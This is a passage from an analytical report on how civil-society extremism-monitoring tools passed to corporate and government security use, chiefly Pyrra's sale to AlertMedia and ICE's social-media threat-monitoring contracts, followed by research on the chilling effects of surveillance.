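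Chang acknowledged the base-rate problem, telling Authentic8 that a program with 99% accuracy would return "millions of false positives" from a billion posts. Starting from a name or a known recruiter's channel avoids much of this problem. If 5,000 posts a month mention an executive and the program wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, a security guard has about 50 irrelevant posts to read each month. So the tool may well work better for a company looking for threats against its chief executive than for a researcher looking for unknown extremists across a whole platform.

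In June 2023, Pyrra Technologies announced $2.3 million in new investment and said that private and public-sector customers were adopting its products. Almost twenty organisations used them, including security teams at Fortune 500 companies, media outlets, non-profit groups and academics. Human Rights First evidently did not object to this mix of customers. Its president, Mike Breen, said in the same announcement that the organisation was proud its lab had fostered the tool.

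One public-sector customer was the US Military Academy at West Point. *Renewal Annual Subscription to Pyrra Platform* (2023), a federal contracting notice published that April, announced that the academy intended to renew its subscription without inviting other bids, for an initial period and up to four optional years. The notice does not state what the academy used Pyrra for. It might have been teaching, research or protecting the campus, which would have very different consequences for the people whose posts the academy read.

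In February 2022, according to InfluenceWatch, Pyrra also published a report on whether a planned protest convoy of truck drivers would disrupt the Super Bowl in Los Angeles. It concluded from the lack of online discussion that people's fears were exaggerated. This content-level work may have spared the drivers a heavier police presence, but if there had been a lot of discussion, the same search would have found the people who were planning to come.

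### The sale to AlertMedia

AlertMedia, which sells emergency alerts and risk information to thousands of organisations, bought Pyrra in April 2025. AlertMedia (2025) said the purchase would give corporate security teams earlier warning of threats, and listed uses "from executive protection and event security to brand monitoring and reputational risk". Chang and his co-founder Eric Curwin joined AlertMedia.

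Executive protection is fairly close to what Human Rights First intended, since the software still searches for threats of violence. Brand monitoring is different because most of what people write about a company is lawful opinion, and the posts that damage its reputation may well be accurate.

AlertMedia relaunched the technology that September as Social Intelligence, a product for monitoring mentions of executives, facilities and brands. In July 2026 it expanded the product's functions for examining individuals. AlertMedia's *Enhanced Social Intelligence* (2026) describes how an analyst handles a worrying post. The analyst searches for the username, and the software summarizes possible threat indicators. The analyst then creates a "Digital Footprint", which links the account to related accounts and past posts. If the result looks serious, the analyst passes the case to a separate system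 that assigns it to a colleague and tracks the response.

As AlertMedia points out, an alarming phrase may come from someone who is only venting, and older posts can help an analyst see that. But the analyst, like the ministry's reviewers, has to compile a file on the person to find out. The announcement gives no error rates for the threat summaries or the links between accounts, and a wrong link would put a stranger's posts into the file.

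By July 2026 the product was processing 15 million records a day from more than 65 sources, according to AlertMedia (2026). Pyrra's figure for 2022 was 100 million messages a week, or about 14 million a day. If the two companies counted in the same way, the volume has hardly changed in four years, so the investment seems to have gone into more sources and more ways of examining them. The customers have changed more than the volume, and none of AlertMedia's announcements about the product mentions human-rights groups or journalists as users.

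The sale is not evidence of misuse, and none of the announcements or contract records describes a customer using the tool against a critic, a union or a protester. Companies receive threats, and their employees have a right to be safe. A Fortune 500 subscription may also have helped pay for a service that non-profit groups used too.

The sale does change who decides whether to grant access. Suppose the company that employs the bus drivers in the earlier example subscribes to such a product. A security analyst there could search for the company's name together with "strike", open the profile of a driver who complains about wages and link it to the driver's posts elsewhere. Human Rights First would probably have refused that analyst access. Now the analyst's employer and the seller would decide, and both have a commercial interest in the decision.

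It is unclear whether this history counts as function creep. Human Rights First said it had built the tool to monitor and challenge violent domestic actors, and brand monitoring falls well outside that purpose. But Koops's definition requires a change that people hardly notice, and the organisations announced nearly every step in a press release.

### The conditions of transfer

A non-profit group that hands a tool to a company could attach conditions, such as licensing the software only for some purposes, keeping a veto over later sales, or requiring the company to keep serving researchers at a low price. None of the public announcements about Pyrra mentions such conditions, including the one from Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Pyrra on its sale to AlertMedia.

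Human Rights First's audited accounts for 2021 do not mention Pyrra, and they list no licence, no payment for the software and no shares in a young private company. This is weak evidence that the organisation kept no stake, because a holding in a month-old start-up could have been worth too little to list. Unpublished contracts may also limit how the tool is used, but a journalist or protester cannot learn from the public record of its transfer what AlertMedia's customers are allowed to do with it.

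Other organisations do publish their terms. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that researches conflict and illicit networks, licenses a database to outside customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy and Prohibited Content* forbids them to harass, stalk or endanger anyone. It also forbids them to surveil or target individuals, but only "in violation of applicable law". In Belarus, where the state lists human-rights groups as extremist formations, an official who tracks their members could argue that the law permits it. C4ADS may cut off a customer that breaks the rules but accepts no duty to monitor what customers upload.

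A different approach is to avoid needing investors. In August 2026 a group of human-rights organisations set up a cooperative to protect their data and build their own AI infrastructure (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data*, 2026). Members normally own and control a cooperative, so an outside company cannot simply buy it. It is still unknown whether this one can raise the kind of money that drew Human Rights First to venture capital.

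### Open Measures

Open Measures reached the security market without a known change of owner. It began during the COVID-19 pandemic as the Social Media Analysis Toolkit (SMAT), a free program with public code. Mozilla Foundation fellow Emmi Bevensee created it with five other researchers and technologists. Several organisations supported them, including the academic research group iDramaLab and Pushshift, which archives Reddit posts.

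A SMAT user typed in a term and saw how often people had used it over time, which hashtags and links appeared with it, and which authors or forums discussed it most. A researcher could use the last function to find out who was spreading a false story about vaccines, and an employer could use it to find out who was writing most about a strike.

Bevensee complained at the launch that other tools were too expensive and served brands instead of the public good. But SMAT later became Open Measures and, according to CommonShare's directory entry *Open Measures*, added paid tiers with more recent data and more sources to its free version. Carahsoft, which resells technology to US government agencies, now has a product page, *AI-Powered and Open-Source Threat Intelligence Platform*, that offers the tool for "Executive & VIP security", brand protection and academic research. Carahsoft also promises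 a view of "shifts in public opinion", which need not involve extremism.

Global Democracy Coalition's *Open Measures* describes the same product as a tool for journalists, researchers and social enterprises, made by people who oppose malicious state actors. Both descriptions can be true. The free version lets a small charity do work it could not otherwise afford, and paying customers may well subsidise that version.

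The reseller's page for Open Measures shows that Carahsoft is offering it to agencies, but not that any agency has bought it. Carahsoft's role is to make buying simple. When Carahsoft (2026) announced a similar partnership with TextOre, another open-source intelligence firm, it said agencies could order through its resellers and an existing government purchasing contract.

### TENSOR and DANTE

Police were involved in the EU-funded TENSOR project from the start, and the Police Service of Northern Ireland coordinated it. Researchers wanted to detect recruitment, radicalisation and the planning of attacks. They combined language analysis, social media analytics and image forensics in one program so that police could see links between fragments of information that they would have missed with separate tools. According to *'Big picture' platforms boost fight against online terror activity* (Irwin,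 2018), forces in Belgium, Germany, Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom were piloting the program in 2018.

A related project, DANTE, included stylometry, the analysis of a writer's vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure. The software uses these habits to estimate a writer's age, gender or education, or to link a text to a particular person. Ernesto La Mattina, who coordinated the project, told Irwin that the method was about 90% accurate in laboratory tests with known participants. That figure is hard to interpret because the tasks differ in difficulty. For gender, 90% is a modest achievement, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Attributing an anonymous post to one of a million possible authors is much harder.

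TENSOR is included here mainly as a comparison, because nobody diverted it from a charitable purpose. Developers who know their users in advance can ask early what the law allows those users to do. Babak Akhgar, a professor who worked on TENSOR, said that many commercial tools are useless to police because using them is unlawful or a court would reject the evidence. Jonathan Middleton, the project's coordinator, said that an analyst would review whatever the system found before recommending action. Human Rights First had no comparable reason to plan for use by a corporate security department when it built Extremist Explorer.

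But police involvement from the start doesn't rule out function creep later. Irwin wrote while the researchers were still testing the first prototype, so could not report how police forces would use the finished system.

### The routes to a surveillance use

A research tool or its contents can reach a surveillance user in four main ways, which differ in how much control the original maker keeps.

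| Route | What the new user gets | Maker's control | Evidence in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of owner | The program, and usually its staff and data | Little, unless the contract sets limits | Documented: AlertMedia bought Pyrra |
| Sale of licences | Use of the program | Can refuse or cancel | Documented: companies and the US Military Academy subscribed to Pyrra |
| Reuse of published code, models or labelled data | A permanent copy | Almost none after publication | Feared |
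| Compelled handover of data | Stored posts, account names and any scores | Can challenge the order, or avoid storing the data | Feared |

People also take know-how from one company to another, and a licence can do little to prevent this. Chang and Curwin took theirs from Pyrra to AlertMedia, where Curwin is now chief AI officer.

Published code is the easiest way for research tools to reach security customers, and probably the hardest to trace. An agency can download *pytopicgram*, the Telegram research library, and use all or part of it without telling anyone. The QinetiQ classifier comes close to a documented example, because its training quotations came from Wikiquote, which volunteers compile for general readers. But QinetiQ's own staff labelled the quotations, so the defence firm reused public text, not a human-rights project's labelled data.

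Publishing a tool also lets other researchers check the code for errors and lets groups in poor countries use it for free. Withholding a simple collection program would inconvenience those groups much more than a ministry, which can pay someone to write another. The case for publishing is weaker for carefully labelled posts in a language that few outsiders read, since these are expensive to make and a ministry might not easily replace them.

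Compelled handover means that a court, police force or intelligence service orders a researcher to surrender data, or seizes the computer. The data could be valuable even if every post was once public, because the archive may include posts that their writers have since deleted. Someone who deleted an angry comment on a strike committee's post the morning after writing it would be safe from a ministry that started collecting posts a week later, unless the ministry could obtain a copy kept by a university.

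The data a project stores therefore matters more here than its software's capabilities. Ceasefire Iraq kept only tweets' identification numbers, so an official who seized its files would have had to ask Twitter for the text, and would have got nothing for tweets that Twitter no longer made available. The archive of 317 million Telegram messages would be much more useful to that official.

### Tools that come from the security world

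Methods and people also move from intelligence work into civil society. According to Dartmouth's *Welton Chang '05*, Chang spent nearly a decade as an intelligence officer in the US Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency, including two tours in Iraq, then worked on online propaganda at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory before joining Human Rights First. Extremist Explorer thus drew partly on military experience even before it became a product for corporate security.

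Researchers may also adopt software made for security customers. Security Magazine describes a team that studied extremist language by collecting posts from Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board, with open-source intelligence software that the US government uses widely. This example shows that researchers and government agencies use some of the same software, but it doesn't prove that the software was first made for the government.

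A program that a large agency pays for may have better translation, more sources and more reliable support than a small charity could finance by itself. But the charity then depends on a supplier that will design new functions for its largest customers. If those customers want to link accounts and rank individuals, a researcher who only needs to count posts may have to buy a tool that analyses individuals.

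### How often it happens

The Pyrra case shows that a tool can pass from a human-rights group to corporate security in under four years, through legal and public steps. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require listing all the monitoring tools that researchers and civil-society groups built in a given period, including abandoned ones, and tracing what happened to each.

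The public record is also uneven. Companies publicize acquisitions to reach customers and investors, but an agency that copies published code has no reason to announce it, and a researcher who receives a secret order may not be allowed to disclose it. Acquisition may therefore look like the usual route mainly because it is the one companies publicize. Showing actual harm would require different evidence, such as a court file or contract record that connects a particular tool to the surveillance of a particular person.

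## What government records reveal about monitoring

Agencies that buy monitoring software leave records, such as invitations to bid, contract awards, privacy assessments and e-mails released through freedom-of-information requests. Invitations and awards show what officials wanted and what they paid for, but evidence that anyone used the software on a particular person has to come from court papers, former staff or the people whom agents visited. Some evidence of each kind now exists for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants.

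### A request that dates from 2020

On 28 February 2020, ICE asked companies to bid for a contract to find online threats against its leaders, staff and buildings. The client was its Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by ICE employees. Under ICE's *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020), the contractor would "monitor and analyze all social media activities" in real time, warn the office immediately of imminent threats and send a report by 11 a.m. every day. The contractor would also rate posts as positive, neutral or negative, and the reports should include the "total number of negative references to ICE", so the programme's scope included criticism as well as threats.

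Five years later, ICE circulated a nearly identical document to find a new contractor, according to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025). The search had begun before Donald Trump returned to office. *Threat Risk & Monitoring Services*, a listing on the contracting website Sweetspot, gave companies until 6 January 2025, two weeks before the change of administration, to describe their experience.

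ICE's later version, a statement of objectives, repeats more than the tasks of the 2020 version. In both documents the agency says, in the same words and without figures, that threats have risen "over the last two years". Both lists of sites to monitor include Vine, a video service that closed in 2017, and StumbleUpon, which closed in 2018. Officials evidently copied the old text, so not every line reflects a new decision. But they added privacy training for the contractor's staff and a daily count of posts by platform. They also deleted the 2020 version's description of the people and buildings to be protected as those "who face threats or harm", possibly just to tidy the text.

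ICE then wrote a more detailed work statement, with final edits dated 28 May 2025. On 4 June the agency published the notice *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), which gave small businesses one week to show they could do the work. The statement attracted little attention until 1 December 2026, when the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of the programme. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), which draws on the investigation and contract data, lists the nine platforms ICE named: Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest.

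### The text analysis ICE asked for

Monitoring starts with a keyword search. YAC News reports that, according to ICE's privacy impact assessment of August 2025, every tool that the Office of Professional Responsibility and ICE's investigative branch use runs searches based on "threat-based keywords". A privacy impact assessment describes what personal data a programme collects and how the agency handles the risks.

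The published accounts don't list the keywords, which largely determine which posts are flagged. In early 2026 an ICE agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, called it self-defence. A search for "ICE", "agent" and "shoot" would find a threat to shoot an agent, but also posts by thousands of people saying that an agent had shot somebody. The Telegram classifier made the same mistake when it treated the word "torture" as a sign of a violation. Here, the people most likely to be wrongly flagged would be those who write about violence by the agency itself.

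The next step is sentiment analysis, in which a classifier labels each post as positive, neutral or negative. ICE wanted these ratings by time of day, by week and by month. Sentiment is a poor way to find threats because it measures how much people dislike ICE. The negative posts would include both "ICE took my neighbour this morning, shame on them" and a promise to burn down an agent's house. A threat also need not contain any hostile words, so the classifier might well label a post neutral if it gives an agent's address and adds "see you tonight".

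A security team could still have an innocent reason to want the count. A sudden rise in hostile posts about one building might justify extra guards there, just as an aid organisation near the imaginary clinic at Serat would want to know if recruitment appeals were increasing. This use is content-level analysis, which does not require knowing who wrote the posts.

In the May 2025 statement, ICE also asked contractors to analyze individual users by tracking their emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. A program of this kind would typically score each post for emotions such as anger or fear, sort it by topic, group the results by account and look for changes. For example, a teacher might post twice a week, mostly about football. If agents detained her brother, she might start posting five times a day, nearly always angrily and about ICE. All three measures would rise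 sharply, though she had threatened nobody. A person planning an attack might show the same pattern, or might go quiet.

In the statement of objectives, ICE told contractors to look for a "proclivity for violence" in people who make threats. The listed signs include pictures of weapons, references to violent acts and "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". The agency also wanted psychological profiles, but it specified no method for producing them and no maximum error rate. In the best comparable research, Lahnala and colleagues predicted which Reddit users would join an incel forum but did not test whether anyone would become violent.

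Within 24 hours of finding a threat, the contractor was to identify the writer by reviewing their other posts and searching public records for a full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, workplace, vehicle registration and criminal history. If that failed, it could provide a photograph, a partial name, a school or the names of possible relatives instead. ICE also asked for facial recognition, for links between one person's accounts and for the content of deleted messages.

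Contractors could use only sources open to the public, and could not get around technical restrictions, talk to the people they were watching or impersonate a real person online. ICE reserved the right to audit them. These rules are hard to reconcile with another item on the list, the "ability to determine which websites were accessed by users" before they made a threat, because browsing history isn't public. A contractor might buy something like it from a data broker, since ICE's list of sources includes "available proprietary sources", or ICE may have asked for something no bidder could provide.

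### What ICE bought

The 2020 request led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence contractor in Washington, according to The Intercept. HigherGov's contract page *70CMSW20C00000001* records that ICE extended a threat-monitoring contract to 20 September 2025. The contract had been due to end on 20 March, the last day of the term offered in 2020.

Two days later, on 22 September 2025, ICE placed an order with Amivero, a small company in Reston, Virginia, after receiving sixteen bids. The trade site OrangeSlices' *Amivero scores a pair of DHS wins* puts the maximum value at $8,186,088.51, including all options. The order runs for up to three years, and YAC News reports that ICE has so far committed $3.4 million. The maximum averages about $2.7 million a year, compared with about $1 million for Barbaricum's contract if the $5.5 million covered the whole term.

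The contract data also list an average of 15 full-time staff. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time employees. If all 15 worked in shifts, three or four people would be on duty at any moment. They could not read "all social media activities" on nine platforms, so the phrase can only describe what the software may search. The keywords and the classifier determine what the staff see, so their error rates matter more than the size of the team.

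ICE has made other monitoring purchases besides the Amivero order. *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reports that the agency acquired software from Zignal Labs, which the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use. An earlier supplier, Giant Oak, searched for "derogatory" posts about the United States to inform immigration decisions under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. A different branch of ICE drafted the *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025) to find immigrants for deportation. Its purpose differs from that of the programme that watches for threats, although news reports sometimes conflate the two.

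### The official defence

DHS says its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence. In the statement of objectives, ICE described threats that began largely on social media and other websites and spread to physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. The department is also concerned about doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details so that others can find that person. An officer whose address is posted next to a call for revenge has good reason to be afraid, even if no one has yet committed a crime.

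Prosecutors have won convictions where posts amounted to real threats, according to Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of August 2026. Searching is the only way to find such posts early. The base-rate problem is also milder for a contractor who starts with the names of a dozen senior officials than for the interior ministry that scanned 10 million accounts.

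To support its case, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says that since Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300%, attacks with vehicles by 3,200% and death threats by 8,000%. An 8,000% increase means 81 times as many, which could be a rise from two death threats to 162 or from 200 to 16,200. When reporters asked for the annual count behind the percentage, DHS withheld it. The figures also don't show how much of the rise came from having more officers on more operations. The increase may be real, but outsiders cannot judge its size, and so cannot judge whether the response is proportionate.

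One available count comes from a court declaration, in which an ICE official said that the agency's Office of Professional Responsibility had investigated 131 cases of doxxing and threats between January 2025 and March 2026. Wired reported the figure, and Techdirt's *ICE Office Of Professional Responsibility Ditches ICE Oversight* (2026) quotes the passage. That is about nine cases a month nationwide. The figure does not separate death threats from posts that named an agent. Other offices probably handled more cases, so 131 is a minimum.

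A DHS spokesperson called any allegation that the department was trying to "squash" free speech "categorically FALSE" and said the agency investigates only credible threats. In response to the December investigation, DHS denied conducting mass surveillance and said it uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties.

Whether the denial is right depends partly on what "mass" means. There is no evidence of a file being kept on everyone who criticises ICE, but the agency did ask in writing for automatic searches of millions of people's posts in order to find a few people. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of DHS who also served under President Biden, told the Monitor that threats against officers cannot justify collecting personal information wholesale.

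### What the programme is known to have done

Contractors prepare daily reports for the Office of Professional Responsibility and compile dossiers on people they flag, according to the Wall Street Journal's investigation. The dossiers have covered US citizens and activist groups that track ICE's movements. They can contain a name, birth date, employer, Social Security number and vehicle records. These details closely match the list in the statement of objectives, so contractors have carried out the person-level work it requested, at least in outline.

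DHS can subpoena a platform for the details of an anonymous account's owner. It has sent hundreds of these subpoenas, at first on its own authority and more recently through grand juries, whose orders are harder to contest. Reddit objected to demands concerning 11 accounts that had only posted criticism of federal actions, and the government withdrew them. Lauren Regan, a lawyer who has represented several people under investigation, told the Journal that the cases she had seen involved "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients are probably not typical, because she works at a civil-liberties organisation, which attracts people with a good free-speech defence. The government's withdrawal of the Reddit demands is stronger evidence.

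Attorneys also told the Journal that most people the government identifies never face charges. Investigators may have looked into a worrying post and responsibly dropped the matter, or they may have had no good reason to start. Readers cannot tell which from the published figures, because nobody outside the government knows how many people it identified or why it closed each case.

The best-documented individual case is Paigelynne Gonyea's. In June 2026 two ICE agents came to a polling station in Syracuse, New York, where she was working during the state's primary elections. They were concerned about an Instagram post from January in which she had allegedly doxxed an agent. The only post she could find credited the Minnesota Star Tribune with identifying Jonathan Ross as the man who shot Renee Good, and called for his indictment. The agents asked her to take the post down and to sign a notice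 that threatening federal officers is unlawful, but she refused.

DHS later alleged that she had published Ross's home address, which would be much more serious, but Gonyea denies it. She has reportedly not been charged, and according to Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, she has requested the evidence behind the warning under public-records law. It isn't known how the agents found her post. A contractor's software might have flagged it, or a colleague of Ross's or a stranger might have reported it. The case shows what can follow from a post that names an agent, but it doesn't show that a text-mining tool was involved.

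The evidence of sentiment monitoring in use comes from a state body rather than from Amivero. Jezebel's *Big Brother Is Watching Your Online Criticism of ICE Crackdowns* describes briefings by Louisiana's fusion centre, an office where law-enforcement agencies pool information. Its staff summarised public feeling about immigration raids and noted that Reddit users were accusing agents of racial profiling. The summaries cover opinions rather than named people, but those opinions are plainly lawful, and it is unclear why a police intelligence office needs them.

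| Function | Requested by ICE | Bought by ICE | Shown in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for threats, with daily reports | Yes, in 2020 and 2025 | Yes, from Amivero | Yes: contractors deliver daily reports |
| Dossiers on people who are flagged | Yes, in 2025 | Probably, as part of the same service | Yes, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| Positive, neutral or negative ratings and a count of criticism | Yes, in 2020 and 2025 | Probably, as part of the same service | Not publicly, though Louisiana's fusion centre reported on sentiment |
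| Tracking a user's emotions and topics | Yes, in May 2025 | Probably, as part of the same service | Not publicly |
| Psychological profiles | Yes, in 2020 and 2025 | Probably, as part of the same service | Not publicly |

The word "probably" is used because the winner of a government contract usually agrees to do what the work statement describes. The supplier may still leave out a function that doesn't work, or deliver charts that nobody reads.

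### How criticism came within scope

ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility was working on "external threats" years before its web page mentioned them. The office signed off on the 2020 request, and redacted e-mails obtained by The Nation show it helping to respond to hostile tweets about an employee while Thomas Homan was acting director, in 2017 or 2018. The only tweet quoted in the e-mails wished that whoever had wounded the man in combat had "finished the job". Officials handled it as a threat, although it was vicious rather than threatening. Some critics describe the programme as a recent change of purpose. Techdirt argues that the office abandoned the oversight of officers and turned to the public, and points out that its web page did not mention "external threats" as late as October 2025.

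ICE had also watched activists before. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the agency used social media to follow the campaigns of the Vermont farm workers' group Migrant Justice, find members to arrest, and compile files on their social circles.

The wording of the contract documents suggests how monitoring came to cover criticism. ICE set out to detect threats to people and buildings, then included "disruptions" to its operations. A person who films a raid and warns people nearby may disrupt it without endangering anybody. Once disruption counts as a threat, software that looks for threats has to look for protest as well. The administration has since gone further by treating organised doxxing of officers as domestic terrorism, a label that, according to Raw Story, it has stretched to cover filming agents at work.

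The reporting format may have had a similar effect. Both versions of the request list the number of negative references first among the statistics, ahead of threats against leaders, employees and buildings. A contractor must deliver a report every day, even if there is nothing to report. On a quiet day there may be no threats, but there will always be criticism, and a company that wants its contract renewed has an incentive to report it.

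Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), takes a less charitable view of the expansion. He told the Monitor, in a remark that appears in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*, that ICE seemed to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes. The records support his claim about effects but contain little evidence about motive, and the copied paragraphs suggest that habit is part of the explanation.

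ICE included counting criticism in the programme's founding document, so "function creep" does not describe the case well. Since 2025, the budget and the number of subpoenas have grown, and a post can now lead agents to visit a person's workplace.

### Critics of Prevent

A British example concerns much smaller numbers. Prevent is the UK government's programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. Schools, hospitals and other public bodies refer people they are worried about to it. The Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, which is linked to the Home Office, looks into complaints about the programme. *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026) presents documents showing that the unit also collected public criticism of Prevent. Smith works for Rights & Security International, a London charity that campaigns on Prevent.

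Between March 2024 and February 2025 the unit recorded 77 "observations" about critics, mostly from X. Many came from individuals. Others were articles in the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph*, or posts by and about campaign groups such as Hope Not Hate, which opposes the far right, and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. Staff filed the observations as "open-source complaints" and tried to verify the claims in them.

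The label suggests a defensible purpose. A parent who believes that a school wrongly referred a child may complain on X without ever filling in a form, so a unit that wants to find such failures has good reason to read these posts. But it could record the allegation without the name. It is also odd to call newspaper articles and campaigners' posts complaints, and Smith reports that the charity could not establish what else the unit did with the records or whether it shared them.

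It is also unknown whether the unit used automated tools. It recorded about three observations every two weeks, which one official could easily manage by searching manually. The case is therefore evidence about officials' interest in critics, and only possibly about text mining. In one respect it goes further than ICE's stated purpose, because the unit was looking for criticism and did not claim that these people were threatening anyone.

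### City police and their suppliers

American police forces were buying similar services a decade ago. *Social Media Monitoring in Boston*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts in 2018, draws on records the organization obtained from the Boston police. Between 2014 and 2016 the force used Geofeedia, a program that collected posts by place and keyword. Its search terms included the hashtag #MuslimLivesMatter and "ummah", an ordinary Arabic word for the community of Muslims. Officers were looking for Islamist extremism, and by choosing those words they treated religious vocabulary as a sign of it. A more accurate classifier would not have prevented this, because the searches did not use a sophisticated classifier.

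The security company ZeroFox made a comparable mistake about individuals. In April 2015 Freddie Gray, a Black man, died from injuries suffered in police custody in Baltimore, and protests and riots followed. ZeroFox's report on the unrest listed DeRay Mckesson and Johnetta Elzie, two well-known Black Lives Matter activists, as "threat actors" and classed them as a physical threat of high severity. *Mother Jones* reported on the document that summer. Both activists had large followings and posted constantly about the protests, which would put them near the top of any ranking by influence. Somebody at the company, or a default setting in its software, wrongly treated influence over a protest as a physical threat.

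Dataminr sends customers alerts about breaking events based on public posts. The Intercept reported in 2020 that the company had relayed tweets about the George Floyd protests to police, and in 2023 that the US Marshals Service had received its alerts about abortion-rights demonstrations. The Brennan Center and the campaign group Data for Black Lives obtained records showing that Washington DC police also used commercial tools, including Dataminr, to follow protest activity.

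Dataminr has long maintained that it supplies news and does not carry out surveillance, which is partly true. An alert that a march is approaching a junction is content-level analysis, and a traffic officer can use it to keep people safe. But the same alert often includes the post it is based on and the writer's account name. Dataminr may build no profile of that person, but an officer who receives the alert can start one with a single click.

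### A Dutch counter-terrorism office

Dutch officials went from monitoring themes to monitoring individuals without buying a service as elaborate as ICE's. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, part of the justice ministry, coordinates other agencies and publishes regular assessments of the terrorist threat. In April 2021 the newspaper *NRC* reported that its staff had for years used fake accounts to follow hundreds of people on social media, including political campaigners and religious leaders. The office had no legal power to gather intelligence on individuals, which Dutch law reserves for the police and the intelligence services.

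Analysts assessing extremist movements need to read what those movements publish and find examples. It is a small step from citing a post to following the person who wrote it for a few weeks to see whether the views are spreading. Repeated over years, this produces a collection of files, and it can happen without any official deciding to monitor critics. ICE's contractors, by comparison, were under orders not to interact with anyone, although the agency did tell them never to let a search reveal its involvement.

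The Dutch office worked in a country with a free press and a parliament that could question the minister. Belarus is less secretive about its monitoring and publishes its list of forbidden channels, but the monitoring is far more dangerous because the state prosecutes people for comments in those channels.

### What secrecy hides

ICE required its contractors to print "Law Enforcement Sensitive" in red at the top and bottom of every page of every report, and to have their staff sign nondisclosure agreements. The reports are federal records that people can request under the Freedom of Information Act, but the label is a sign that the agency will resist releasing them. ICE's examples of sensitive information include statements of work written before a contract is advertised, the kind of document that revealed the programme.

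According to the privacy assessment, the agency does not directly notify people whose posts it collects, and they can avoid collection only if they stop posting or restrict who can see their posts. Gonyea learned that ICE had an interest in her when agents came to see her. Without such a visit, someone the software had flagged by mistake would not know that their file was inaccurate and so could not correct it.

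Privacy assessments are supposed to make up for this, and US law requires agencies to write them before starting a new collection of personal data. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*, a study of earlier DHS programmes, criticised official notices for giving only the vaguest outline of what the department did, and officials for rarely discussing whether the programmes worked. The 2025 assessment gives more detail about procedure. ICE approved it a month before the Amivero order and more than five years after first requesting the same service, although older assessments may have covered the earlier contract.

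Different government records leave out different information. The e-mails about the hostile tweet show a report that the employee felt threatened, but officials blacked out the name of the person who made the report. Contract databases name the company and give an exact price, but contain almost nothing about how the service was used. The Home Office refused outright to release its documents on Prevent until the charity appealed to the Information Commissioner, the UK's information regulator.

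The most useful missing figures are the number of posts ICE's contractors flagged in a year, the number of people they identified, and how many of those cases ended in a charge or a conviction. ICE could publish these totals without helping anyone who wanted to attack an officer. Outsiders could then calculate the programme's precision in the same way as for the classifiers tested on Arabic tweets or Telegram posts. Publishing the keyword list would be riskier, because people who make real threats could learn to avoid the words on it, but an independent inspector could examine it in private.

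The DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, has opened an audit of ICE's surveillance and biometric programmes after two senators asked for one, according to 404 Media's *Inspector General Investigating Whether ICE's Surveillance Tech Breaks the Law*. Lawsuits over the subpoenas may force ICE to explain in court why it selected particular posts.

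## Studies of self-censorship and of security benefits

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or association because they fear surveillance or punishment. Paigelynne Gonyea refused to take down her post about the shooting in Minneapolis, but if she had decided in January not to write it, nobody could have counted the missing post. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on why the effect is so hard to measure. There is usually no proof of what people would otherwise have said, but if researchers believe everyone who claims to have been silenced, anyone can make the claim.

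Monitoring software archives only what people posted, so it can't measure self-censorship. If ICE's daily count of negative references to the agency fell by a third, the count wouldn't show whether people had come to like the agency, lost interest in it or become afraid of it.

### Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from internet companies. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), tested whether the news made people more cautious about what they read. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He counted their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled about 81 million.

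The monthly average fell by 19% after the disclosures, but that could reflect a decline that had already begun. Penney therefore fitted a trend line to the months on each side:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013 + error

Here a is the starting level and b is the monthly growth before the disclosures. "After" changes from 0 to 1 in June 2013, so c measures the sudden jump and d measures the change in monthly growth.

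With all 48 articles included, the drop was about 995,000 views, a third of the total for May. But the article on Hamas had drawn heavy traffic during two conflicts in Gaza, which distorted the trend lines. Without that article, the drop was about 694,000 views, or 24%, and views went from growing by 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000 a month.

Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% at that point. Penney subtracts this, which leaves a fall of roughly 10%, twice what Marthews and Tucker had found in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms. The 10% figure is therefore a fairer estimate of the chilling effect than the 30% given in some accounts of the study.

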